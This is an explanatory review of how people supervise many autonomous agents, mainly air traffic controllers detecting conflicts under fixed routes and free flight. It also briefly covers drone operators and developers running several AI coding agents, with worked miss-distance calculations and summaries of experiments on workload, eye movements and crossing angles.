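# How people oversee many autonomous agents at once: displays, warning cues and monitoring load

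## What does overseeing many agents involve?

Overseeing many agents is a branch of what engineers call supervisory control. One person, the supervisor, watches a group of agents and steps in when one needs help or when two are about to get in each other's way. An agent is anything that acts on its own towards a goal while a person oversees it, such as an aircraft with its crew, a drone, a warehouse robot or an AI program that writes code. Most of the firm evidence comes from decades of psychological research on air traffic controllers. Studies of people who supervise several AI programs are recent and small, and it is not yet clear how far the findings on controllers apply to them.

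### Three supervisors at work

An air traffic controller is responsible for keeping all the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, clear of each other. Crews need the controller's permission to change route or altitude, and they report to the next controller when they enter another sector (Hoekstra, 2002, *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*). The display is a map seen from overhead (Palmer, 2008, *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues*). Altitude appears as digits in a label beside each aircraft, so controllers have to work out in their heads which aircraft is above which. Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this weakness in *Design and Evaluation Study of Visual Analytics Decision Support Tools*. Much of the skill lies in arranging traffic so that there is less to watch. For example, a controller will put two aircraft on the same route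 at different altitudes, even when neither is going to overtake the other, because the pair then needs no further attention.

The drone operator's work is less orderly. One person might oversee four drones inspecting a long bridge, each on its own route, while watching a map, four camera pictures and four battery readings. If one drone stops in a gust of wind, the other three keep flying unwatched while the operator deals with it. Unlike the controller, the operator must also look for cracks in the bridge.

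The third supervisor is a software developer with several AI coding agents open in separate windows, each working on its own task. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers, who most commonly ran three agents at once. A frequent annoyance was finding that an agent had stopped some time earlier to ask a question.

### What counts as a conflict

In general terms, a conflict is a situation in which two or more agents will interfere with each other if nobody intervenes. Aviation has the most exact version. Hoekstra defines a conflict as a predicted loss of separation, and a loss of separation as the moment when two aircraft come closer than the prescribed minimum. The usual minimum under radar is 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. One of the two is enough to keep a pair legal, so a conflict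 exists only if, at some time *t* within the period that the controller is looking ahead,

horizontal distance(*t*) < 5 nautical miles **and** vertical distance(*t*) < 1,000 feet.

A small difference in position can determine whether two aircraft are in conflict. Suppose two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at 480 knots, on tracks that cross at right angles. The first is 40 miles from the crossing point and the second is 46 miles from it. They will pass 4.2 miles apart in a little over five minutes, which is a conflict even though they would not collide. If the second aircraft had been 48 miles out, they would have passed 5.7 miles apart, and the controller would not have needed to intervene.

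The 5-mile separation is a convention that depends on how well the controller knows where the aircraft are. In the United States, *Radar Separation*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prescribes 5 miles for most en-route traffic below 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that, and allows 3 miles under stated conditions, such as close to the radar antenna. Over the ocean, out of radar range, the tracks that Hoekstra describes were 60 miles apart.

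The distance that counts as too close for drones and robots depends on the vehicles and the site, so each experiment has to set its own threshold.

Software has no physical distances to monitor, and conflicts between agents are less clearly defined than conflicts between aircraft. The most obvious conflict is two agents changing the same file. In an example from Long and colleagues, one agent is to repair the page numbering of a list of support tickets and another is to add an export button. Both tasks change the same file, so it is safer to do them in turn. If the edits fall in different parts of the file, however, ordinary version-control software may combine them without trouble. Agents can also conflict without sharing a file, as when one writes tests for a feature whose behaviour another is still changing. A missed conflict in software usually takes hours to reconcile, while one between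 aircraft may kill people, which is one reason to be careful about applying findings from one setting to the other.

### From noticing to intervening

To handle a conflict between two agents, a supervisor notices the pair, judges whether they will interfere with each other, decides which one to move and how, and then intervenes with a radio call or a typed instruction. Air traffic researchers group these four steps into two, conflict detection and conflict resolution.

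Noticing and judging are treated separately here because they fail for different reasons. A colour or a flashing label might have helped a controller who never looked at a pair of aircraft. A controller who looked but wrongly concluded that the pair would pass safely needed better information about where the two were heading. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a review by an expert panel, made much the same distinction when it explained why airliners carry an automatic collision alarm. People are poor at watching for very rare events and at predicting how two paths will interact when speeds keep changing. The discussion below is mainly about noticing and judging, and covers deciding and intervening where they compete for the supervisor's time.

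An operator's presence does not prove that any of these steps takes place, and Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn against inferring oversight from it. They argue that when agents are opaque, adapt and hand work to other agents, the operator has a poorer idea of what they are doing and less time to step in. Their review of testing practice includes no measurements of operators, but their argument shows why such measurements are needed.

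### Free flight

Whether people can oversee agents that choose their own paths became a pressing question in aviation in the 1990s. Airliners mostly flew along airways, fixed routes that once ran from one radio beacon to the next. Modern navigation had made the beacons unnecessary, but Hoekstra explains that the airways stayed partly because they let one person monitor a whole sector, since trouble could arise only where airways crossed, where an aircraft was climbing or descending, or where one overtook another. Twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, and the airways let a controller ignore most of them.

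Under this order, airlines used more fuel and time than they would have on direct routes. The FAA's *Advancing Free Flight Through Human Factors* (1995), the report of a workshop of about 70 specialists, traces their campaign for more direct routes back to the deregulation of the American industry in 1978. The idea became known as free flight. A committee of RTCA, where industry and government develop aviation standards together, defined it as instrument flight in which "operators have the freedom to select their path and speed in real time". Controllers would impose restrictions only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading airports, keep traffic out of reserved airspace and ensure safety. In one simulation cited by the National Research Council, the saving on a set of cross-country routes was 6 percent of fuel or, for the same fuel, 15 minutes.

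People meant different things by "free flight". Some wanted only the freedom to plan a direct route, while others wanted crews to avoid one another without asking anyone. In the GAO's *Free Flight Initiatives*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, controllers keep the final say. In Hoekstra's mature version, crews take over separating aircraft from controllers, using an on-board system that predicts conflicts and suggests how to resolve them.

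Wherever controllers kept the responsibility, they would have to watch traffic that they no longer directed. The National Research Council gave several reasons to expect them to lose track of it. People remember a change less well when they have only watched it than when they have made or approved it. Aircraft would also no longer follow predictable lines at evenly spaced altitudes, and controllers rely on that regularity to grasp a sector at a glance. Remington, Johnston and colleagues (2000) studied this problem in the laboratory in *Visual Search in Complex Displays*. Cockpit alarms would be based on the time left before two aircraft meet, whereas controllers think in miles. Routine radio work might shrink, but monitoring would grow. The panel preferred a larger set of direct but fixed routes, with controllers on the ground keeping authority over separation.

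Hoekstra was much more optimistic. His simulations suggested that with direct routes and the traffic of the time over Western Europe, an aircraft in the upper airspace would meet about one conflict (a predicted loss of separation) an hour, and airline pilots in a flight simulator coped with far more than that. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Hoekstra had given the job to the crews. One conflict an hour is a light load for a crew, but a controller with twenty such aircraft would face about ten an hour, since each involves two aircraft, and would have to find each conflict among the 190 pairs.

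Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997) put controllers in that position in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*. Ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre in Florida worked simulated traffic from their own region under four sets of rules. In the baseline, pilots followed the customary routes. In the second condition, they flew direct but asked before deviating. In the third, they deviated without asking but told the controller, and in the fourth and freest, they deviated without telling the controller. Controllers made seven operational errors in the freest condition and six in the other three combined. The difference is worrying, but the researchers noted that thirteen errors are too few for any statistical conclusion.

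### Measuring detection

Errors of that kind are rare even in a simulator, so experimenters usually show people many displays or pairs of agents, some with a conflict and some without, and ask them to report any conflicts. They then count four kinds of result. Reporting a real conflict is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a conflict where there is none is a false alarm, and reporting nothing where there is none is a correct rejection.

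The total number of right answers is a poor measure of a supervisor's accuracy, as the invented counts below show. Each supervisor sees 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 20 are in conflict.

| Supervisor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Conflicts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reports only when sure | 8 | 12 | 3 | 977 | 98.5% | 40% |
| B, reports when in doubt | 19 | 1 | 29 | 951 | 97.0% | 95% |
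| C, never reports anything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98.0% | 0% |

Because conflicts are rare, accuracy depends mostly on correct rejections. A has the best accuracy but misses more than half of the conflicts, and C is more accurate than B even though C's results could come from someone who wasn't watching. B is vigilant, but 29 of B's 48 reports are false alarms that would send a pilot out of the way unnecessarily.

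Hits and false alarms also have to be read together, because anyone can raise the number of hits by reporting more freely. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment, distinguishes between how well someone can tell conflicts from harmless pairs and how readily they report a conflict. Its measure of ability is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A scores about 2.5 and B about 3.5, so B is better at telling conflicts from harmless pairs, as well as readier to report.

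Response time is the time between when a conflict appears and when the supervisor reports it. It matters because a hit thirty seconds before loss of separation is worth much less than one five minutes before, though the table would count them alike. Some studies divide this interval. Zohrevandi and colleagues tested new displays with 14 licensed controllers and timed how long they took to start working on a conflict and how long they took to resolve it. These two measures partly separate the early steps of supervision from the late ones.

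When the number of agents varies, researchers often fit a straight line to the times:

search time = *a* + *b* × number of agents.

The search slope *b* is the time that each additional agent adds, while *a* is the time that does not depend on the number of agents, such as the time taken to press the key. If people need 6 seconds with 12 aircraft and 9 seconds with 24, the slope is a quarter of a second per aircraft. A slope near zero means that people find the conflict about as quickly on a crowded screen as on a sparse one. The slope is easy to misread when it is based only on the conflicts that people found, because somebody who gives up early on crowded screens will show a flatter slope and miss more conflicts.

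Experiments nearly always contain far more conflicts than real work does. Hoekstra tripled the traffic density and then tripled the conflict rate again, to nine an hour per aircraft, to give his pilots something to do. People who expect a conflict every few minutes probably look harder than people who have not seen one all day, so laboratory detection rates are likely to overstate how well supervisors detect conflicts in real work.

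### Measuring workload and awareness

Workload is how much a task demands of a person, and researchers most often measure it by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on scales from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare these six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose which item in each pair mattered more. The number of times an item is chosen is its weight, and the final score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain mean. In air traffic studies, controllers sometimes also give a single workload rating every few minutes while they work.

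In their free-flight simulation, Endsley and colleagues measured controllers' workload with NASA-TLX and with ratings the controllers gave every five minutes during the runs. NASA-TLX scores rose as the aircraft gained freedom, but the five-minute ratings did not change. It is hard to say which measure to believe.

A more basic limit of effort ratings is that people cannot report what they did not notice. A supervisor who has stopped checking half of the screen may honestly describe the work as light, and one who missed a conflict has no reason to rate their own performance lower. The controllers in this study saw no difference in how well they had done under the four sets of rules, but the supervisors from Jacksonville who stood behind them rated the controllers' performance lower in the two freest conditions than in the baseline. Their ratings are also open to doubt, because these supervisors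 could see how the traffic was behaving and may have expected it to go badly.

Situation awareness is knowing what the agents are doing, what it means and what will happen next. Endsley and colleagues tested it by freezing each simulation at four random moments and asking the controllers about the traffic. This method, called SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, because researchers can check the answers against the simulator's record. At the higher levels of free flight, controllers knew the positions of fewer aircraft and were worse at saying which sector an aircraft would enter next and whether it was following its instructions.

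Workload and awareness tend to move in opposite directions. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles in an inspection task. But this is a tendency across a whole study. An individual supervisor may be busy and fully aware, or idle and unaware, so neither measure can replace the other. One weakness of SAGAT is that it tests memory. A controller who reads an aircraft's call sign off the screen instead of memorising it will lose marks, even though this habit does no harm at work.

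## How do people spot a conflict between two moving agents?

A conflict is harder for a controller to spot than a single red aircraft because neither of the two aircraft involved needs to look unusual. Both may be on sensible routes at sensible altitudes, and the problem is only in how their paths relate to each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a conflict search as a comparison of predicted flight paths, in wording reproduced by SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, a page in an online safety reference.

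The supervisor therefore has to search pairs of agents, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. With *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 7 agents to 20 gives the supervisor about three times as many agents to watch but about nine times as many pairs, 190 instead of 21. Checking all 190 at two seconds each would take more than six minutes, and some of the aircraft might have met by then.

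### Calculating the miss distance

For two aircraft that fly straight at constant speed, a short calculation shows whether they will conflict. Let *p* be B's position minus A's, and let *v* be B's velocity minus A's. After a time *t*, B's position relative to A is *p* + *tv*. The two are closest when

*t* = −(*p*·*v*)/|*v*|².

Here *p*·*v* is the product of the eastward parts of *p* and *v* plus the product of their northward parts, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. The miss distance is |*p* + *tv*|. If *t* is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart.

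In a right-angle crossing like the one described earlier, aircraft A starts at (0, 0) and flies east, while B starts 40 nautical miles east and 34 miles south of it, at (40, −34), and flies north. They are at the same altitude and both cover 8 miles a minute. Then *p* = (40, −34), *v* = (−8, 8) and *p*·*v* = −320 − 272 = −592. Since |*v*|² = 128, the closest approach comes after 592/128, or about 4.6 minutes. Each aircraft has flown 37 miles by then, so B is 3 miles east and 3 miles north of A. The distance between them is √18, or about 4.2 miles, which is a conflict. If B starts 2 miles farther north, at (40, −32), they pass 5.7 miles apart and there is no conflict. On a screen half a metre wide that shows 200 miles of airspace, those 2 miles take up 5 millimetres.

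When both aircraft fly at the same speed, there is a shortcut:

miss distance = *g* × cos(*θ*/2),

where *g* is the difference between their distances from the crossing point and *θ* is the angle between their headings. In the first example *g* is 6 miles and *θ* is 90 degrees. The same 6-mile gap would give a miss distance of 5.5 miles at 45 degrees, which is legal, but only 2.3 miles at 135 degrees. So no single rule of thumb about the gap works at every angle.

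### What controllers check first

Controllers start with whatever will rule out a conflict fastest, rather than working through this calculation for every pair. Pompanon and Raufaste (2009), in *The Intervention Trigger Model*, showed 30 experienced French controllers 56 pairs of aircraft, one pair at a time, and recorded their eye movements. Each aircraft had a line showing where it would be in one minute and a label giving its speed, call sign and altitude.

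Controllers took about 2 seconds to respond to pairs on diverging courses and about 2.5 seconds if the pair was not diverging but the altitudes differed. If the pair was not diverging and the altitudes matched, they took between 3.8 and 5.4 seconds on average. They responded fastest to diverging pairs even though, for most pairs, they looked at the altitudes before anything else. Pompanon and Raufaste suggest that controllers pick up the headings from the corner of the eye while reading the altitudes, and that seeing two aircraft diverge is quicker than comparing two numbers.

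For the pairs that survive both checks, the researchers propose that the controller judges which aircraft will reach the crossing first. The controller reads the speeds and compares how far each aircraft is from the crossing. If the nearer aircraft is also faster, it will get there well ahead and the pair needs no action. If the two are about equally far away, the controller intervenes unless their speeds are very different. A computer simulation of these steps matched the average response times to within a quarter of a second, but the researchers had devised the steps to explain the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a match to new data would be.

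Half of the controllers said whether each pair of aircraft was in conflict, and the other half said whether they would intervene. On the hard pairs, those asked about intervening answered more than a second faster. Controllers seem able to decide to intervene without first working out whether the aircraft would come too close.

Distance matters as well as arrival order. *Determinants of Conflict Detection* proposes that controllers' sense of risk depends on three horizontal distances: the first aircraft's remaining distance to the crossing, the miss distance, and, for aircraft changing altitude, the distance between them when their vertical separation reaches 1,000 feet. According to Pompanon and Raufaste, these distances account for about half of the variation in experts' judgements.

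### Scanning a full display

Experiments that show one pair at a time don't test how people search for conflicts among many aircraft. McClung and Kang (2016) studied this search in *Characterization of Visual Scanning Patterns in Air Traffic Control*. They asked 25 controllers from the Indianapolis centre to call out conflicting pairs on displays of 12, 16 and 20 aircraft. They concentrated on the first full scan, meaning everything a controller looked at until they had seen every aircraft at least once.

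Raw eye movements look chaotic because people keep glancing back at aircraft they have already seen. When McClung and Kang removed the repeat visits, patterns appeared in most of the recordings. With 12 aircraft on the display, 9 of the 24 usable recordings showed a roughly circular sweep around the screen, 6 showed a zigzag from one side to the other, 6 mixed the two, and 3 fitted neither. With 20 aircraft, the recordings were spread almost evenly over these four types. Controllers may change strategy when the screen fills up, but the layout could also explain the change, because the study used only one layout for each number of aircraft and the 20 aircraft lay more or less in lines.

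Controllers took longer and made more comparisons as the number of aircraft rose. McClung and Kang counted a comparison only when a controller kept going back to aircraft already seen, which took at least three looks. During the first scan, controllers averaged about two comparisons with 12 aircraft, three with 16 and four with 20, while the number of possible pairs rose from 66 to 120 to 190. So they gave this kind of attention to only a few pairs, at least on the first pass. They must have dismissed the rest at a glance or never considered them as pairs, and we can't tell which from eye movements. The difference matters for safety because a pair that nobody has considered may well be the one in conflict.

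People without training are bad at spotting conflicts. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking*, a review, describes an experiment by Landry, Sheridan and Yufik in which 14 novices watched 14 targets, which form 91 pairs. The novices found few of the conflicts but also raised few false alarms. They did not look significantly more often at the targets they reported than at the others. This is another reason not to treat the number of glances as proof that someone has noticed a problem.

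### Two models of the judgement

The calculation above assumes that both aircraft will hold exactly the speeds on their labels, which wind and weight make unlikely. *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) presents a model that accounts for this uncertainty. In the model, the controller imagines each aircraft flying at the lowest and highest speeds it might plausibly keep. At any future moment, each aircraft could then be anywhere on a short stretch of its path. If the two stretches come within 5 miles of each other at the same moment, the controller intervenes.

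Loft and colleagues set the limits at 2 percent either side of the current speed for experienced controllers and 1 percent for trainees, with some random variation between judgements. In the 5.7-mile example, B reaches the crossing first, so the pair would pass closest if B were slow and A fast. Ignoring the random variation, 2 percent limits mean they could pass as little as 4.6 miles apart, so the expert intervenes. The trainee's 1 percent limits give a minimum of 5.1 miles, so the trainee leaves them alone.

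To calibrate the model, the researchers tested 13 controllers from the Brisbane centre, who had 15 years' experience on average, and 7 trainees with one year of training. Each participant saw 36 pairs of aircraft with miss distances from 0 to 20 miles and could use the prediction tools on the display. Both groups intervened in every real conflict, but the controllers were more likely than the trainees to intervene when the aircraft would have passed safely.

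An older study by Bisseret, cited by Loft and colleagues, found much the same. Only 30 percent of the aircraft pairs in which his experts intervened would have broken the separation rule. By the measures of signal detection theory, trainees were better than experts at telling conflicts from harmless pairs. But an unnecessary intervention does little harm compared with a missed conflict, and a rough judgement with a wide margin also saves time.

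The model fits these results closely, but so might a simpler account in which experts add a fixed cushion to whatever they predict. Under the 2 percent rule, the margin for equally fast aircraft crossing at right angles grows from about 1 mile when they will meet in four and a half minutes to 3.4 miles when they will meet in fifteen, whereas a fixed cushion would stay the same. The 2007 experiment included meetings from 5 to 15 minutes ahead, but the paper breaks down its results only by miss distance. Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2009), in *A Theory and Model of Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control*, later developed the idea into a broader theory of how controllers adapt to the constraints they work under.

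None of this explains why one person may answer differently when shown the same pair twice. Other researchers treat the judgement as a race between two answers, "conflict" and "no conflict". Evidence for each builds up from a random starting level at its own rate, and whichever reaches its threshold first becomes the response. For each answer,

time to reach threshold = (threshold − starting level) / rate.

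Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence for each answer starts at 2 and has a threshold of 10. Evidence for "conflict" grows by 4 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" by 2.5. "Conflict" reaches its threshold after 2 seconds, while "no conflict" would have needed 3.2, so the person reports a conflict. Because the rates vary from trial to trial, the wrong answer sometimes reaches its threshold first. Someone who is afraid of missing a conflict can lower the threshold for "conflict". They will then report conflicts faster and more often, but with more false alarms.

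In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the judgements of 24 people, who each made 2,400. Each judgement was about a pair of aircraft whose paths crossed at 90 degrees. Conflicting aircraft would have passed within 1.5 miles of each other, and harmless pairs would have stayed at least 8.5 miles apart, so there were no borderline cases. People working without advice still got only about 89 percent right. They had at most eight seconds for each pair, and the slower aircraft would often have reached the crossing first.

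Like signal detection theory, the race model separates ability from caution, but it also uses response times. There is some evidence that these parts of such models correspond to something real. *A sequential sampling account of response bias and speed-accuracy tradeoffs* tested a related model and found that instructions to favour one answer mainly changed the model's criterion, while instructions to be fast or accurate changed its threshold. In *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026) used a race model to study people who judged pairs while remembering to respond differently to certain aircraft. When the memory task became harder, the 48 participants had less capacity for judging conflicts. A supervisor trying to remember an unfinished job may therefore judge pairs less well, even while looking at them.

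### Which crossing angle is easiest?

Eisma, Looijestijn and de Winter (2020), in *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects*, used moving dots to study a simplified form of conflict detection. They showed 35 students and recent graduates 36 videos of two dots converging at the same speed, and asked them to hold down a key whenever they thought the dots would collide. The paths met at 30, 100 or 150 degrees. In half of the videos the dots collided after 18.3 seconds, and in the other half they missed each other by about three dot widths.

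Participants did best when the angle was 30 degrees and worst when it was 100. Five seconds into the collision videos, 36 percent were holding the key to report a collision at 30 degrees, compared with 20 percent at 100 and 19 percent at 150. When the dots were going to miss, false reports peaked at 30 percent for the 30-degree angle, 56 percent for 100 degrees and 40 percent for 150. Participants therefore detected collisions earlier and made fewer false reports at 30 degrees, so they were better at telling collisions from misses and not just more willing to press the key.

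Participants' eye movements suggest how they spotted conflicts. At 30 degrees, they followed the dots smoothly and almost never looked at where the paths would meet. Four seconds into the video, their gaze was there in only 1 of 420 cases. Two dots travelling nearly side by side at the same speed will collide only if they are level, and a dot that is behind stays behind, so people may only have needed to compare the dots' positions. At 150 degrees, they may have been able to see whether the dots were offset from a head-on line. Eisma and colleagues could think of no comparable shortcut at 100 degrees.

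Earlier experiments reviewed by Eisma and colleagues point in other directions:

| Who took part | What they judged | Angles compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students | Whether moving objects would conflict | 45, 90 and 180 degrees | Most accurate at 180 |
| 556 flight-school applicants | Where two paths would cross | 45, 90 and 135 degrees | Fastest and most accurate at 90 |
| Students in one study, controllers and trainees in another | Whether to intervene between two aircraft | 45, 90 and 135 (or 150) degrees | More interventions and more false alarms at small angles |

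Some of these results only seem to conflict. The flight-school applicants had to locate a crossing point, which is clearer when two lines cross at right angles than when they are nearly parallel. Judging whether two aircraft will reach that point at the same time is a different skill.

The results on intervention depend partly on the 5-mile rule. For two equally fast aircraft, an error of 1 mile in judging how far one of them is from the crossing changes the predicted miss distance by 0.9 miles at 45 degrees, but by only 0.4 miles at 135. Someone unsure of the positions therefore has more reason to be cautious at a narrow angle, and Loft and colleagues gave a similar explanation. Aircraft that cross at a narrow angle also stay too close for longer. At 8 miles a minute, a pair on a collision course spends about 98 seconds within 5 miles of each other, before and after the crossing, if the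 angle is 45 degrees, and about 41 seconds if it is 135. The Dutch experiment avoided this complication because its dots had no protected zone around them. People also made both more interventions and more false alarms at narrow angles, which suggests greater caution rather than poorer perception, so these results are compatible with the finding that narrow angles are easiest to judge.

Training probably widens the gap between the two kinds of study. The students in the dot experiment treated misses and false alarms as about equally bad, whereas controllers lean towards intervening. Watching which dot falls behind is also less useful to controllers, because aircraft fly at different speeds and one that is behind may catch up. Motion is harder to see on controllers' displays, too. Eisma and colleagues found that people did somewhat better when the dots moved smoothly than when they jumped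 twice a second, and the simulated radar screens used by Loft and colleagues and by McClung and Kang updated only every five seconds.

Distance across the screen matters too. Two aircraft that are each 40 miles from the crossing are 21 miles apart if their paths meet at 30 degrees and 77 miles apart if they meet at 150. With only two dots on the screen, the wider spacing takes a few extra eye movements. On a full display, other aircraft are likely to lie in between, as Loft and colleagues point out, and the supervisor may never consider the two as a pair. This is one reason angle can matter on crowded displays, such as those of Remington and colleagues, even if a wide-angle pair is easy to judge once found. When the display shows only two aircraft at equal speeds, narrow angles are probably the easiest. We can't assume the same for a working controller, because these experiments change too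 many other things along with the angle.

### Missing a conflict and mishandling one

When a supervisor fails to prevent a conflict, it is often unclear whether they overlooked it or saw it and did the wrong thing. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, tried to distinguish these two errors. After an hour's practice in simulated air traffic control, 24 students worked through six 16-minute scenarios. One scenario with 12 aircraft contained two scripted conflicts. In the first, two aircraft, one of them climbing, would come too close after 140 seconds. The second involved three aircraft and gave the students 240 seconds to prevent the conflict.

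Of the 24 students, 8 resolved the conflict between two aircraft. Those 8 had looked at the two aircraft for a total of 36 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the others. Together, the 16 who failed made one intervention that affected either aircraft. Most of them had apparently not noticed the conflict.

About half of the students resolved the three-aircraft conflict (the paper gives the number as 11 in one place and 13 in another). The students who failed had looked at the aircraft for at least as long as those who succeeded (82 seconds against 69), but had intervened less than half as often. Navia and colleagues conclude that these students had seen the conflict but could not work out how to resolve it.

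This reading is reasonable, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers inferred detection from gaze and interventions, and a student who has just changed an aircraft's altitude will keep looking at it to see what happens. There was also only one conflict of each kind, and the two differed in timing as well as in the number of aircraft. Still, the students did worse on the conflict that the researchers had labelled easy, which was easy to resolve but had to be found first. Navia and colleagues suggest that a display should alert a supervisor who has not noticed a conflict, and offer possible solutions to one who has noticed it but is stuck.

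## Does an orderly arrangement of agents make conflicts easier to find?

If supervisors miss conflicts because they never compare the two agents involved, arranging the agents so that fewer pairs need comparing could help. Air traffic control has long done this with fixed routes and altitude rules. Free flight would have removed much of this structure. In experiments, controllers found conflicts about as well without fixed routes as with them, although controllers say they depend heavily on the structure.

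### How order shortens the search

In *Mitigating Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, Histon and Hansman (2008) studied how controllers use the order in traffic, drawing on visits to control centres, interviews, traffic records and experiments. Controllers who described their traffic often started with the main streams and fitted individual aircraft into them. These streams can stay the same for years, as in one sector of the Boston centre, where an east-to-west stream dominated in samples taken between 1998 and 2005.

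A controller has fewer pairs of aircraft to compare when the aircraft fly in a stream. Suppose aircraft A, B and C follow one another along a route at the same altitude. If A and B are safely apart, and so are B and C, the controller doesn't need to compare A with C, because C would get too close to B first. With ten aircraft in the stream, the controller therefore compares 9 adjacent pairs instead of all 45 possible pairs.

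Where two streams cross, the controller can treat the problem as one of timing. By the miss-distance formula given earlier, two aircraft that cross at right angles at 8 miles a minute stay 5 miles apart if they reach the crossing at least 53 seconds apart. The angle between two fixed routes never changes, so the same gap works for every pair at that speed. On free routes the necessary gap would vary with the crossing angle, from 41 seconds at 45 degrees to 98 seconds at 135 degrees. Controllers learn such patterns, though they may not think of them in seconds. SKYbrary gives the example of an experienced controller who knows that one aircraft at point A and another at point B will mean a conflict at point C.

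Altitude rules split the traffic into groups that can't conflict with each other in level flight. Eastbound aircraft normally fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, so two that meet head-on are at different altitudes. Giving each coding agent its own files follows the same principle. The table below gives the number of comparisons for 20 aircraft in level flight at equal speeds.

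| Arrangement of 20 aircraft | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| No order | 190 |
| Five altitudes, four aircraft at each | 30 |
| Two streams of ten at one altitude, crossing once | 37 at most |
| One stream at one altitude | 19 |

The 37 is made up of 9 gaps within each stream and up to 19 between successive arrivals at the crossing. Real savings are smaller, because speeds differ and aircraft climb and descend. Histon and Hansman point out that grouping by altitude works only while few aircraft are changing altitude.

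Fixed routes also make it easier to predict where an aircraft will go. A controller who assumes an aircraft will keep flying straight will be wrong if its route is about to bend, and controllers who forget a planned turn can lose separation. One controller told the researchers that "standard routings makes projection infinitely easier". Controllers who know the routes will also quickly notice when an aircraft has missed its turn.

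An orderly arrangement helps only if the controller knows the routes. Histon and Hansman argue that a trainee who doesn't recognise the streams has to treat each aircraft as a separate problem, even in a well-ordered sector.

### Leaning on the routes when traffic is heavy

Controllers don't always insist on this order, and in light traffic they often offer crews a short cut. Histon and Hansman looked for signs that controllers change strategy as traffic grows. They used data that Howell and colleagues published in 2003 on how much farther aircraft flew through American control centres than the shortest path required. The extra distance grew with traffic until a centre reached about 30 percent of its peak traffic, stayed roughly constant up to about 70 percent, and then rose slightly.

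They suggest that controllers with few aircraft can follow each one individually and allow short cuts. As traffic builds up, controllers keep most aircraft on the standard routes, where they need to compare each one mainly with its neighbours. Near capacity, the standard routes fill up, and controllers have to send some aircraft on longer routes to make room. This account fits Kumbhar's (2024) point in *Guiding Visual Attention to Relevant Flights* that clearing an aircraft directly to the far side of a sector takes more monitoring, so controllers usually avoid it when they are busy. However, the evidence is indirect because it is based on distance flown, not on what controllers were thinking, and bad weather or congestion elsewhere could also lengthen flights at busy times.

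If the account is right, order creates a hidden risk because it lets a controller accept more aircraft than they could manage without it. When a thunderstorm suddenly closes a route, the controller may have to go back to comparing aircraft in pairs, with far too many to compare.

### One crossing point or many

Histon and Hansman tested whether order makes conflicts easier to find with 12 graduate students in aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students watched simulated aircraft cross a square sector 200 miles wide and pressed a key when they were sure that two aircraft would need to be moved apart. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, some from left to right and the rest from bottom to top.

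The researchers changed only how tightly each group kept together. In the point layout, both groups flew in single file, so conflicts could occur only where their paths crossed. In the line layout, one group flew in single file and the other was spread out, so conflicts could occur anywhere along the line. In the area layout, both groups were spread out and a conflict could occur almost anywhere. Each layout had six conflicts and 52 aircraft in total, with 6 to 12 on the screen at a time.

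Students spotted conflicts earliest in the point layout and latest in the area layout. They also missed more conflicts and raised more false alarms in the area layout than in the point layout. Half of them said the area layout was hard partly because it had "too many airplanes", although all three layouts had the same number.

The results for warning time and misses partly overlap because the researchers counted a missed conflict as having zero warning time. Layouts with more misses would therefore have shorter average warning times even if students had spotted the remaining conflicts equally early. But the single crossing also did better on false alarms and in the students' opinions, so its advantage is probably real.

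It's less clear how much of that advantage would carry over to a working sector. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed, and an aircraft crossed the whole screen in about 45 seconds, which left little time to compare pairs. The point layout was also an extreme case, since a student could just watch the middle of the screen. On the other hand, the area layout was more orderly than free flight would be, because its traffic came from only two directions and always crossed at right angles.

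### Removing routes and altitude rules

Remington and colleagues ran four experiments in which air traffic controllers searched a traffic display for conflicts. Free flight would remove fixed routes and altitude restrictions together, so comparing the old system with the new one could not show which of the two mattered. The researchers therefore tested traffic with both fixed routes and altitude restrictions, with only one of them, and with neither. They also varied the amount of traffic, the time left before the conflict and the angle at which the two aircraft would meet.

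Removing the altitude restrictions made controllers only slightly worse at detecting conflicts. Removing the routes barely hurt their performance, and in some cases they did better without them. The amount of traffic and the timing and angle of the conflict had strong effects in all four experiments. Colour-coding the aircraft by altitude substantially shortened detection times.

The number of aircraft and how two of them would meet therefore affected detection more than whether they were following routes. Removing the routes might make conflicts easier for a controller to find if it also thinned out the traffic.

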